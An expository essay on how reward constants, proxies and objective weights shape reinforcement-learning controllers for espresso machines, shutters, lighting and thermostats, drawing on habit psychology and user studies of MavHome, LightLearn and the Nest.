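Each override makes someone wait about a minute. If the firm values that minute at 50 cents (€30 an hour), the user-oriented schedule is the best of the three at 300 watts. At 50 or 5 watts, ignoring wear on the machine, it is best to leave it on all the time, as the firm was already doing. The controller's reward included neither money nor waiting time, so maximizing it could not show which option was best.

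### Why the afternoon disappeared

The break-even chance of a request is c / (r⁺ + r⁻). The sum r⁺ + r⁻ fell from 0.9 to 0.7, so the break-even chance rose by about 29% (0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29). The running time fell by about 65%.

Changes in demand over the day can explain the difference. Van Moffaert and colleagues don't give the energy penalty, but if it is 0.09 per slot, the required chance of a request is 10% with the first pair of constants and 12.9% with the second. The morning peak, at 20%, exceeds both. If afternoon demand is steady at about 0.7 cups an hour, the chance of a request per slot is 11%, which exceeds only the first.

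There are 31 slots between 10:50 and 16:00. With the first pair of constants, keeping the machine on earns the controller 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.009 per slot, or 0.28 for the whole afternoon. With the second, it loses 0.013 per slot, or 0.40 in total. Because the slots are so alike, the whole afternoon drops out of the schedule at once. A penalty for cold starts would add to the effect, since a controller that has turned the machine off after the morning needs more than a small gain to justify starting it again.

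On these figures, five hours of coffee service depend on a gain of 0.28, about half the bonus for a single cup. The group's learning curves were still fluctuating noticeably after 50 days, so the exact closing times may be partly due to chance. The group also tested only two pairs of constants, too few to show whether a further cut would have closed the machine altogether or changed nothing.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) ran a much finer test on heating in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a Brussels house with a heat pump and tried twelve weights on discomfort, from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, never heating earned the highest reward. Energy use depended strongly on the weight between about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that, a fivefold increase in the weight raised energy use by only 3 to 9%. They conclude that a single reported weight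 means little unless readers know where it falls relative to the sensitive range. The Brussels espresso constants apparently fell inside such a range, and the espresso group had no way to know that in advance.

Choosing weights by trial is normal in this field. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling control that found 68 reward structures with weights set by trial. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) describes results as highly sensitive to the weights, which often need manual tuning for each building. Its benchmark divides each reward term by a scale based on the building type and a standard controller's performance, so that one weight can express roughly the same trade-off in thousands of buildings. This scaling would have helped with the espresso machine's missing units, but someone would still have had to choose the weight.

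### Waiting one minute or ten

The 2012 simulations show that the best schedule depends on the device as well as the two constants. Van Moffaert and colleagues invented the six users' habits instead of measuring them, and let the controller decide every minute. Over 100 simulated days, overrides of the coffee maker fell from as many as 60 a day to just under five. The best schedule started a little before eight and kept the machine on for most of the working day, with a 15-minute break at 14:00 and a few gaps of only minutes. Van Moffaert and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect either too little data or the machine's quick start-up, which makes even short shutdowns worthwhile.

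Van Moffaert and colleagues then modeled a water dispenser instead of the coffee maker by doubling the idle cost, cutting the start-up cost to a quarter, lengthening the warm-up from one minute to ten, and removing two users. The new schedule shut the machine down from 12:30 to 13:30 and briefly around 11:00, and overrides stayed high. They attribute the shutdowns to the new costs, which is plausible, since doubling the idle cost doubles the chance of a request needed to justify leaving the machine on. But they made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

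The most important change for the person at the dispenser is that an override now means waiting ten minutes instead of one. The group mention no change to the user's constants. If those stayed the same, the controller treated a ten-minute wait as no worse than a one-minute wait, in the same experiment where it shut the machine down more readily.

### Computers left on and coffees given up

The Brussels system used substitutes for two things it couldn't observe. One was a person's presence, which it inferred from network activity, although two of the six employees regularly left their computers on all day. Van Moffaert and colleagues expected this noise to do little harm, and they were probably right, because presence is an input to the controller's predictions and doesn't affect the reward. If a computer is always on, its signal is the same whether or not anyone wants coffee, so splitting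 the records by it wouldn't improve a regression tree's predictions. The 2012 simulations included a similar case, a user who was often in but never drank anything.

The presence data may have added very little. The group describe drawing presences and requests from separate distributions. If nothing in the simulation linked the two, knowing who was in would not have helped the controller predict demand any better than it could from the time of day alone.

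Errors in the second substitute are more serious because overrides enter the reward. Someone who finds the machine off may start it and wait, but may also go without coffee or get one elsewhere. If they don't start it, the controller records a slot with no request, no penalty and no electricity used, which the reward counts as a good outcome.

The break-even rule can include such people. Let p be the chance that someone wants coffee and q the share of those who start the machine when they find it off. Being off now costs p·q·r⁻, so the machine should be on only if

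p > c / (r⁺ + q·r⁻)

With the user-oriented constants, the denominator is 0.9 if everyone perseveres (q = 1). If half the people give up, it falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as with the energy-oriented constants when everyone perseveres. So an office could choose the user-oriented settings and still get the short schedule because half its staff don't press the button. The override count would also look good, because it leaves out the people who gave up.

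The bonus limits the damage here, because a machine that is on still earns 0.5 for each cup. But the two 2013 papers differ on whether there was a bonus. In the companion paper, Van Moffaert and colleagues say they consider only negative feedback, sensibly reasoning that nobody bothers to praise a machine for working. The main paper gives the positive values. The papers could both be right, because the meter can detect a cup from a running machine and trigger the bonus without anyone expressing an opinion. The bonus would then be a reward for matching a habit. Without the bonus, the denominator is q·r⁻, and if everybody gives up, no probability of a request is high enough to justify turning the machine on.

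### Six people, one constant

The controller received the same bonus whoever wanted the coffee, and the meter couldn't identify the drinker. An employee who drinks four cups a day therefore counts four times as much as one who drinks a single cup, and the schedule favours the hours when heavy drinkers want coffee. Van Moffaert and colleagues suggest that the machine went off at 14:00 in the 2012 results because demand from three heavy drinkers dropped then. Someone whose only coffee is at 16:30 would have little effect on the schedule. If a colleague never drinks coffee but wants the firm to save power, only the designer's energy penalty reflects that preference.

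Counting every cup equally is a defensible way to add up convenience, but not the only one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes asking each stakeholder how much different outcomes matter, scaling everyone's answers to the same length, and averaging them. Optimising the average then maximises the stakeholders' mean welfare, and nobody gains influence by having stronger or more frequent demands. The paper also mentions fairness-based rules as an alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey about training AI models on human feedback, objects that a single reward number fixes the trade-offs between people while hiding how they were made. Nobody chose to count every cup equally for the espresso machine; it followed from having one power meter.

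The conflict over coffee is mild because a machine that is on serves everyone, and people disagree only about when that is worth the electricity. Temperature is harder to share. *FaiR-IoT* (2021) points out that a setting that suits one member of a household may not suit another who is more active or stressed. *FAIRO* (2023), which also simulates a home with several people, uses a desired temperature of 62°F for sleeping and 77°F for relaxing. If two people share a thermostat and one is asleep while the other relaxes, every setting leaves at least one of them 7.5°F or more from their desired temperature.

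An average can hide how badly one person fares. *OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) simulated a district of five residential buildings and scored the indoor temperatures against the comfort ranges of four groups of people. When the reward covered only energy goals, mean satisfaction was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.85 for young men, 0.78 for middle-aged women, 0.65 for people with health sensitivities and 0.12 for elderly women. When a language model rewrote the reward given each group's score, elderly women's satisfaction rose to 0.80 and the other groups reached 1.00, with slightly lower energy costs. The first reward had no comfort term, so this isn't a test of a shared comfort constant, and the range for elderly women is based on only 298 votes. But the remedy required a separate score for each group, which a meter on a shared coffee machine can't provide.

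### Keeping energy and comfort apart

The Brussels group were unhappy with using a single reward number. In the companion paper, Van Moffaert and colleagues criticise earlier systems that assume a person's feedback and the system's own reward encourage the same behaviour. A heater that minimises energy hardly ever runs, and one that maximises comfort runs almost constantly, even when the extra comfort is negligible. They argue that saving energy and serving human interests are separate, conflicting objectives, and that people will usually want some compromise.

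Their next step was to keep the objectives separate inside the controller. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, store one Q-value for each objective, so each action has an energy estimate and a comfort estimate. To choose an action, the controller has to combine them, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

SQ(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a)

For a controller that works with tables, this changes less than it seems to. Each estimate follows the usual update, with a* as the action that has the highest weighted sum in the next state s′. Multiplying the two updates by their weights and adding them gives

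new SQ(s, a) = old SQ(s, a) + α × [(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) + γ × SQ(s′, a*) − old SQ(s, a)]

That is ordinary Q-learning with the single reward w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. Two sets of estimates with fixed weights therefore lead to the same behaviour as one set, and the weights serve the same purpose as the earlier constants. Keeping two sets lets the designer see a policy's expected energy and comfort separately.

A weighted sum also can't reach every reasonable compromise. One schedule *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three espresso schedules dominates another, because each step down in cost brings more overrides. On the published costs, the user-oriented schedule scores best when an override is priced between 38 and 88 cents. If it had cost €300 a year instead of €192.86, it would still be a real compromise between the other two, but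 one of them would score better at any price. The set of undominated schedules, called the *Pareto front*, would be non-convex there, and a weighted sum never selects points in a non-convex part of the front.

Van Moffaert and colleagues therefore propose the Chebyshev function instead. It measures how far each objective falls short of the best value seen so far, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. They ran both methods with many weights on a test problem where a submarine trades travel time against treasure and the front bends the wrong way throughout. The Chebyshev policies covered more of the possible trade-offs, scoring 938 against 762 on a standard measure of coverage. The method still needs weights, but they report that it depends less on their exact values.

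The formula also has a theoretical weakness. Ibrahim, Lecoeuche and colleagues point out in *Multi-Objective Deep Q-Networks for Domestic Hot Water Systems Control* that Q-learning relies on adding up rewards over time, which non-linear formulas like this one don't allow. They went back to the weighted sum for their simulated water heater. Varying the weights produced policies ranging from one that cut energy costs by about 10% with almost no loss of comfort to one that saved up to 18% with a slight loss.

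Even with the objectives separated, their comfort reward was a constant −10 whenever the water was below the user's minimum temperature and 0 otherwise. The penalty was the same whether the water was one degree too cold or twenty, and whether this happened at three in the morning or during a shower. Someone still has to decide what counts as a unit of discomfort before separating the objectives can settle how comfort trades against energy.

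Another option is to replace the weight with a firm limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a ventilation controller whose reward covers only temperature, while a separate rule overrides any action that would let indoor carbon dioxide exceed 1,000 parts per million. This removes one weight from the reward and makes sense where a health standard supplies the limit. A comfort limit, however, can reintroduce a weight without anyone noticing. Liebeskind and colleagues required their learning controllers to stay within the comfort range at all times. This was sometimes physically impossible, so the automatically adjusted weight on discomfort rose to its ceiling of 100 in every run. The designers had chosen that ceiling, and the energy use depended on it. An office could instead set a limit such as one override a day. Someone would still have to choose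 that number, but employees would find it much easier to discuss than −0.4.

Other methods change who chooses the weights, and when. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) developed a way to learn many compromises together, so nobody has to fix the weights before training. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a policy that takes the weights as an input, which lets a user adjust the trade-off after training. Some researchers ask people to compare outcomes and infer the weights from their answers, an approach that *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces back to at least 2018.

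For the espresso machine, this would be an improvement. The six employees could compare the three schedules and decide whether saving €125 a year, or €2 if the 5-watt measurement is right, is worth an extra minute's wait on most days. They would be choosing between results they understand, and they could argue about the choice. But the inconvenience column counts overrides, so a colleague who had stopped trying to get coffee in the afternoon would count as zero.

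## Rewarding a match with the usual routine: MavHome and the shutter agent

The espresso controller received its bonus when somebody wanted coffee and the machine was on. A designer can tie the reward more closely to habit by rewarding the controller for doing what the resident usually does at that moment. A Portuguese team did this for shutters and lights in 2018. MavHome, a project at the University of Texas at Arlington in the early 2000s, took a related approach. Its controller carried out the resident's routine by default and learned from penalties which steps to leave out.

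### A home that plays back the routine

The MavHome team automated their own lab and a campus apartment where a student lived. The big assumption in *Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments*, by Youngblood, Cook and Holder, is that "people are creatures of habit" whose activities recur often enough for sensors to detect the patterns. They needed this kind of assumption because the sensors and devices had about 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of states, too many for a controller to learn about one by one.

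Two programs searched for the resident's routine. One of them, Active LeZi, predicted the resident's next action with a method borrowed from text compression. It treated each event as a letter, split the history into phrases, and counted how often each phrase occurred. It then predicted the next action from what had usually followed the latest few events, blending the counts for shorter and longer phrases.

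The other program, Episode Discovery, searched for recurring sequences, such as the resident walking into the living room and turning on the corner lamp. It ranked each sequence by how much the whole record would shrink if every occurrence were replaced with a brief reference, so long and frequent sequences ranked highest. Youngblood and Cook (2007), in *Data Mining for Hierarchical Model Creation*, reason that automating these sequences has the greatest potential impact. But the ranking doesn't measure how much the resident cares about each sequence. Turning on a lamp every night without thinking ranks above turning on a porch light twice a year for a guest.

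The decision program, ProPHeT, joined these sequences into a model of the resident's day. It identified the sequence that was probably under way, found the next step it could perform itself, and performed it. It learned with the Q-learning update, except that it used the value of the action the current policy would choose next instead of the value of the best available action.

Youngblood and Cook describe a negative reward when the resident immediately reversed an automated action, for instance by turning a light back off. An action also brought a negative reward if it conflicted with Arbiter, a rules engine that held safety rules and the resident's standing instructions, such as never turning off the night light. They mention no bonus for getting an action right and don't give the size of the penalties. In *A Learning Architecture for Automating the Intelligent Environment*, Youngblood,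 Cook and Holder (2005) write that the reward could be fixed, based on a rule of thumb, or calculated from something like the change in utility costs.

The controller thus took its actions from the resident's routine, and the penalties could only discourage some of them. If the resident had a habit he no longer wanted, the model included it like any other, and nothing discouraged the controller from repeating it until he promptly reversed the action or wrote a rule against it.

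### What the 72.2% counted

The project's best-known result is a 72.2% cut in the resident's interactions with the home. Youngblood and colleagues measured comfort by how often the resident operated a device that the system could have operated for him. They trained the programs on recordings from the apartment and then replayed one typical day in a simulator. An average day had 10,310 events, nearly all from motion sensors, and only 18 were uses of the lights. The full system left 5 of those 18 for the resident, so the 72.2% cut represents 13 uses of the lights.

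Youngblood and Cook report a similar test on a simulated week in the lab:

| Controller | Apartment: lighting interactions left, of 18 | Apartment: reduction | Lab: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active LeZi's predictions alone | 17 | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Model without the higher-level sequences | 12 | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| Full system | 5 | 72.2% | 76% |

The comparison is decent evidence that recognising whole sequences helps. Active LeZi alone did badly because its predictions were correct only 40 to 60% of the time on new data from the apartment, down from 99.99% during training. For a different resident with more varied days, the full system needed seven weeks of training data and cut interactions by 60%.

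The 72.2% is a seriously incomplete measure of comfort because it counts the switch presses the controller saved but not the actions the resident didn't want. A controller that turned on every lamp at dusk would also save many presses. A recorded day also can't show how the resident would have reacted to a light that came on by mistake. The 2005 paper that reports the figure lists reinforcement learning among the techniques still under investigation, so the 72.2% probably comes more from the model of the resident's routine than from anything the controller learned from his corrections.

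The team later ran the learned policy in the apartment, and Youngblood and Cook report that the resident was mostly satisfied. They also noticed two problems. The living room light took about two seconds to come on, so he sometimes pressed the switch himself even though the controller had chosen the right action. More importantly, he didn't always reverse wrong actions, and over time his daily activities changed somewhat to fit the automation. The actions he tolerated brought no penalty and added nothing to the count of manual interactions. Mozer had listed the same mutual adaptation among the lessons of his own house, though he was both its resident and its designer.

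His stated wishes weren't a perfect guide either. In an earlier summer trial, Youngblood and colleagues found that rules a resident had asked for worked well most of the time, but loosely defined ones made the home do things he didn't want at that moment.

### One point for the usual quarter-hour

Mirra, Silva and Analide, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Smart Homes*, define the reward by the resident's habits. They divide the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes and give each action, such as opening the shutters or turning on the lights, its own learning program. Each program picks one slot and earns +1 if the resident usually performs the action then, and −1 otherwise.

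The program keeps one weight for each slot, and all 96 start out equal. It normally chooses the slot with the largest weight, but 20% of the time it picks one at random. It then adjusts the chosen weight to reduce

loss = −log(π) × A

where π is the weight of the chosen slot and A is the reward minus a baseline of zero, which is just the reward. After a +1, reducing the loss means raising the weight, and after a −1 it means lowering it.

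Mirra and colleagues simulated a day worker and a night worker by adding random variation to realistic daily routines. They trained the programs on 30 days of this data, repeating each day 1,000 times. Each program therefore made 30,000 choices, about 6,000 of them random, or some 60 random tries per slot. The program settled on slot 32 (8:00) for the day worker's shutters and on quite different times for the night worker.

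The random tries disturb no one here, because the program only compares its choice with a log. In a real bedroom they would be unbearable, since the shutters might open at three in the morning. Using a log also left very little for reinforcement learning to do. The slot that matches the log most often earns the highest average reward, and anyone could find it by tallying the 30 days.

Mirra and colleagues deliberately designed their programs without state, so the method does not have to learn how the best action varies with the situation. The shutter program learns one time of day and uses it every day, without information about whether it is Saturday, the sun is up, or the resident is at home.

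The resident can also disagree with actions the system suggests and decide which actions to automate at all. Mirra and colleagues included these controls because earlier research had found that fear of losing control puts people off smart homes. In their demonstration, the day worker objects to the time chosen for turning off the light, and the rewards shift away from it. They report that the feedback outweighed the historical data, but not by how much. Giving feedback priority makes sense because an objection concerns the action in question, while the log only shows what the resident used to do. But if the effect lasts, and one objection on an unusual evening can outweigh a month of records, the program may have the same problem as Mozer's lamp, which changed its behaviour after a single press.

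Mirra and colleagues also want to help people "avoid wrong habits" and move toward a routine they desire. To do this, they plan to make the reward depend more on feedback and sensor readings and less on the resident's past pattern. The existing reward can't help because it gives the top score to the usual slot by definition. If the day worker is trying to get up at 7:30 and keeps failing, a program that opens the shutters at 7:30 gets −1 every morning that he oversleeps.

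### Thirty invented mornings

The +1/−1 rule also gives every miss the same −1, whether the agent opens the shutters 15 minutes too early, five hours too early or too late. In an invented example, a resident opens her shutters at 8:00 on 12 of 30 days, at 8:15 on 10 and at 8:30 on 8. She hates being woken by daylight but doesn't much mind pressing the button herself, so each quarter-hour early counts as 5 units of annoyance and each quarter-hour late as 1.

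| Shutters open at | Days matched | Average +1/−1 reward | Average cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:45 | 0 | −1.00 | 9.33 |
| 8:00 | 12 | −0.20 | 4.33 |
| 8:15 | 10 | −0.33 | 1.73 |
| 8:30 | 8 | −0.47 | 1.13 |
| 8:45 | 0 | −1.00 | 2.13 |

The controller picks 8:00, the most common time, and is early on 18 of the 30 days. It is one quarter-hour early on 10 days and two on the other 8, for a total of 26 quarter-hours. At a penalty to her of 5 per quarter-hour, that averages 4.33 a day. Opening at 8:30 is never early and reduces her average penalty to about a quarter of that, but it matches her time on only 8 days, so it earns the controller less reward.

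The best time follows from a simple comparison. Let F be the share of days on which she has opened the shutters by a given time. Waiting one more quarter-hour costs 1 on those days and saves 5 on the others, so it pays as long as

5 × (1 − F) > F, or F < 5/6

F is 0.40 at 8:00 and 0.73 at 8:15, both below the threshold, so the controller should wait until 8:30, when F reaches 1, to open the shutters. If opening early and opening late were equally bad for her, the threshold would be 1/2 and the best time would be 8:15. The controller's choice of 8:00 is right only if opening a quarter-hour early is at most two thirds as bad for her as opening a quarter-hour late.

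A resident who needs to be at work by nine and sleeps through alarms might assign a penalty of 5 to opening the shutters late and 1 to opening them early. With the same 30 mornings in the log, 8:00 would then be the best choice, with an average penalty of 0.87. The log doesn't record which kind of resident produced it. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour are meant to estimate such penalties, but they need more information than a list of times.

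Counting manual interactions, as MavHome did, would make things worse for the light sleeper. She has to open the shutters herself on up to 22 mornings if they open automatically at 8:30, but never if they open at 8:00 or even 3:00. Only a penalty for closing them again would count against the early times, and after being woken she may pull the blanket over her head instead of closing them.

### Stale popcorn

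The example assumes that the resident opens the shutters when she wants them open, which may not always be true. Habits often begin as a means to some goal, but according to Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, the place where a person has repeated an action can eventually trigger it directly, and may also suppress alternatives. If she started opening the shutters at 8:00 for a job she has since left, the bedroom can still prompt her to open them.

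Experiments with rats first demonstrated this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food less appealing, by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with nausea, and return them to the lever, which no longer delivers food. Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

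Neal and colleagues ran a version with people at a campus cinema. They gave 98 people a box of popcorn, an hour old or a week old, to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers, and weighed the boxes before and after. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema and how much they liked the popcorn they got. People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did.

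In the cinema, people with weak habits ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale, and those with moderate habits ate 20 points less. Those with strong habits ate about 63% of their popcorn, with no statistically significant difference between fresh and stale. In the meeting room, the strong-habit group ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale. Their preferences apparently determined how much they ate in the meeting room but had much less influence in the cinema.

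A second experiment kept all 89 participants in the cinema but made some of them eat with their non-dominant hand. As before, strong-habit participants who used their usual hand ate similar amounts of stale and fresh popcorn. Those who used the other hand ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, though this difference fell just short of significance.

In the first cinema, the strong-habit group ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, with a margin of error from 23 points less to 4 points more. Neal and colleagues describe these habitual eaters as eating equal amounts of both, which slightly overstates their data. It is safer to conclude that a strong habit weakened the influence of taste but may not have removed it.

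De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, objects to the interpretation. People who always eat popcorn at the cinema may feel that the outing is incomplete without it, and may put up with a bad taste for that reason. They would then still be pursuing a goal other than enjoying the taste. This would also explain the meeting room result, since there was no cinema outing to complete there. It fits the second experiment less well, because popcorn should complete the outing whichever hand people use to eat it. De Houwer presents his account as a possibility that needs testing.

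His objection suggests a different mistake with the shutters. A resident who opens them on a dark winter morning may want to check the weather, or may like starting the day that way, but a designer might conclude that the action is a habit with no purpose because it lets in no light.

Laboratory attempts to create such habits in people have mostly failed. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to make people's responses inflexible through extra training, and failed each time, even though two of the attempts repeated the task from a 2009 study that had reported success. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) tested 107 students, using money instead of food as the reward so that the devalued option lost them money. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students adjusted as soon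 as the payoffs changed. Those who didn't had often misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of two earlier studies in the same paper also found that people who appeared to act from habit were more likely to still want the food.

In these failures, researchers tried to build habits in a few days, whereas the popcorn eaters already had theirs before the study. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that people have habits, and cite experiments in which the same people responded from habit when forced to answer quickly but followed their goals when they had more time. A resident reaching for the shutter button half asleep seems closer to the hurried case, though none of these experiments tested that.

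MavHome adapted to changes in a resident's behaviour, so it could miss a habit that had outlived its purpose. Youngblood and Cook simulated a year with a virtual worker and replaced two of its routines after six months. The system detected a 4.5% drop in its performance within a week, discarded its model, and took five weeks to learn a new one. If a resident's wishes change but her behaviour doesn't, performance doesn't drop and the system keeps its old model. Neal and colleagues cite studies of people who moved house and, away from their old cues, began to act on their goals again. A controller that used the log from the old house in the new one could restore their old routine.

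### The case for learning from routine

Even so, people usually intend what they do out of habit. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing, whether habit had prompted it, and whether they had intended it. Habit had prompted 65% of the actions, and 76% matched the person's intentions. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) adds that 46% were both habitual and intended. So people intended about seven in ten of their habitual actions, compared with more than eight in ten of the rest.

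Seven in ten is a useful starting point for a controller that learns from a log without asking questions, particularly for a lamp or a shutter, where a mistake does little harm. But the percentage covers everything people did, including work and exercise, and may be quite different for switches. It also doesn't account for timing, since someone who fully intends to open the shutters may not want them open at 8:00.

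Asking people has its own problems, because they may misjudge why they act. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* describes a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students and an online experiment with 809 adults about helping. In both, the strength of a person's habit predicted behaviour at least as well as mood and other inner states, but people's explanations favoured the inner states. In a pilot for the popcorn study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. A resident who says she opens the shutters because she likes the morning light may be making the same mistake. She may still know whether she wants them open tomorrow, so a designer would do better to ask her that than to ask why.

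A habit can also be a better guide than what the resident wants at the time. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, argues that psychologists were wrong to set habits against goals, because people rely on habits to reach their long-term goals. Someone who has spent months training herself to open the shutters at 8:00 may still want them closed when the time comes. A controller that has learned her routine opens them anyway, while one that has learned from her corrections leaves them closed, which may annoy her later.

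## Lights and thermostats that learned from real occupants

LightLearn, a lighting controller trained by reinforcement learning, ran for eight weeks in five working offices, whereas MavHome's best-known result came from a replayed day and the shutter agent's residents were simulated. June Young Park, Thomas Dougherty, Hagen Fritz and Zoltan Nagy built LightLearn at the University of Texas at Austin. According to UT Austin, the occupants found the lighting slightly better than what they'd had before.

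### Eight weeks in five offices

UT Austin's *Presentation on LightLearn at the International Building Physics Conference* describes the method the team tried in a single office. The controller detects how bright the room is, whether the light switch is on, and whether anyone is there, and it can turn the light on or off.

During a training phase, the program records how the occupant uses the switch and how the room responds. It uses these records to build a *Markov decision process*, a model containing the possible states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. It then finds the best policy by *value iteration*. The value V(s) of a state is the most discounted reward the controller can expect from that point on:

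V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

The sum covers every state s′ that could come next, each weighted by its probability P. The program can start with every value at zero, then apply the formula to all the states repeatedly until the values stop changing. The espresso controller also made repeated passes, but it used stored records, while value iteration uses the model's probabilities.

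A model lets the program predict an action's effects without trying it on the occupant. But like the espresso machine's records, the model contains no evidence about situations that never came up during data collection.

The team compared LightLearn with lights on a fixed schedule and lights controlled by occupancy. UT Austin reports that LightLearn kept the lights on for less time than traditional motion sensors did, and quotes Park saying that such a controller can save "about 21% more energy" without sacrificing comfort.

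The energy result is much larger than the improvement in satisfaction, but they have different baselines. The occupants compared LightLearn with their previous lighting, whereas the 21% is apparently relative to motion sensors. The team calls the alternatives "control scenarios", so the occupants probably didn't work under each of them and couldn't say which they preferred. Instead, the team compared comfort across the scenarios using calculated measures, such as the number of hours when comfort needs went unmet. They concluded that only LightLearn balanced comfort and energy successfully. One of the alternatives could still have used less electricity or left comfort needs unmet for fewer hours.

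Some of the saving may have come from better sensing. Motion sensors leave the lights on for a fixed delay after the last movement, can turn them off while someone is sitting still, and may turn them on even when there is enough daylight. The single-office version of LightLearn measured brightness and detected people through the Bluetooth signals of their phones and wearables. A fixed rule using the same equipment might have saved much of the same electricity. But it would not have learned separate settings for each occupant, as LightLearn did, and occupants differed in how much light they wanted.

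The team describes the site as "our own offices", so some occupants may have been the designers or their colleagues. A slight improvement reported by so few people is weak evidence that LightLearn made anyone more comfortable, but better evidence that it could save electricity without annoying them.

### A thermostat that learns from the dial

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. The manufacturer didn't disclose the algorithm, which may not have involved reinforcement learning or any reward. According to Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012), the device learned from the temperatures that users selected by hand. The thermostat took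 about a week to turn these into a schedule, which it then kept revising.

Nest Labs describes its strategy as "not solely energy savings" and gives comfort high priority. It expects the schedule to benefit people who "train the thermostat wisely". Its estimate that the device saves an average of $173 a year comes from a simulation in which the training has already worked. In the simulated homes, the learned schedule lowers the heating from 70°F to 62°F every night, while the comparison home stays at 70°F around the clock. When the company calibrated its model with data from early 2012, it reported average savings of 19.5% for devices "with a good schedule". That average would exclude homes where the thermostat had learned a bad schedule.

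Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most people liked the thermostat, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. The learning impressed them less. Nine people said it remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it worked badly. (Yang and Newman call the nine more than half of the participants, but they are more than half only of the 17 whose opinions the paper lists.) Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or steady temperatures, which are easy to learn. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and most participants were technically skilled. Other buyers may have found it harder to notice and fix a bad schedule.

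The thermostat's learning feature could copy a single adjustment to other days. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, quote a man who set 75°F at 4:30 on a Wednesday and later found that the feature had added the same setting to Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday.

Some users thought the Nest overrode their choices, and others thought it learned from them too quickly. One participant called it "arrogant" for changing a temperature he had chosen for that evening. Another complained that it turned temporary changes into daily ones. A thermostat could satisfy both users by holding a new setting for the whole evening and waiting for more evidence before repeating it the next day.

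### Why people turn the dial

The man who complained about temporary changes was happy with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat, and the Nest then treated the lower setting as his daily preference. A thermostat that waited for an adjustment to recur would ignore one unusual evening, but it would still mistake the regular needs of a guest who stays for two weeks for a routine that continues after she leaves.

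Other adjustments had little to do with temperature. One man constantly changed the setting in his first week "because it was fun to do", and found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it, started again, and limited himself to three changes a day, so the thermostat was now learning from behaviour he had altered to train it.

Residents may also disagree with each other. One father set his schedule manually because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who in his view chose needlessly high or low temperatures and often forgot to adjust them before going out. The version of the Nest that Yang and Newman studied couldn't identify who had turned the dial. If one person sets 72°F and another sets it back to 68°F, each may want the temperature they chose, but neither setting is the household's preference. A device that keeps the latest setting favours whoever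 adjusted it last, while the father's manual schedule favoured him. Yang and Newman interviewed only the main user in 15 of the 19 households, including his, so their study lacks his family's account.

A resident can also be wrong about how heating works. Nest Labs reports that many people choose an exaggerated temperature in the hope of heating or cooling the house faster, which doesn't work. A furnace with a single output level, for example, produces heat at the same rate whether the target is 70°F or 80°F. A resident who comes home to a 64°F house and wants 70°F might set the thermostat to 80°F. If she then turns it down to 70°F, that later setting is much better evidence of what she wants. If she forgets, the house gets too hot and the record contains only the 80°F setting. The Nest tried to discourage exaggerated settings by displaying how long the house would take to reach the chosen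 temperature.

Some adjustments only undo a device's mistake and give no new information about the resident's preferences. The Nest's Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature if the motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours. One participant was working at home when Auto-Away let the house warm to about 80°F. He set the temperature back to 73°F, turned the feature off, and walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him.

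Even a temperature someone chooses every day may be warmer than they need. Yang and colleagues describe a woman with a manual thermostat who normally raised the heating from 64°F to 70°F when she got home in winter. She once forgot, and realised only after her husband remarked on the cold two days in a row. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. A controller trained on her usual adjustments would have learned that she needed 70°F.

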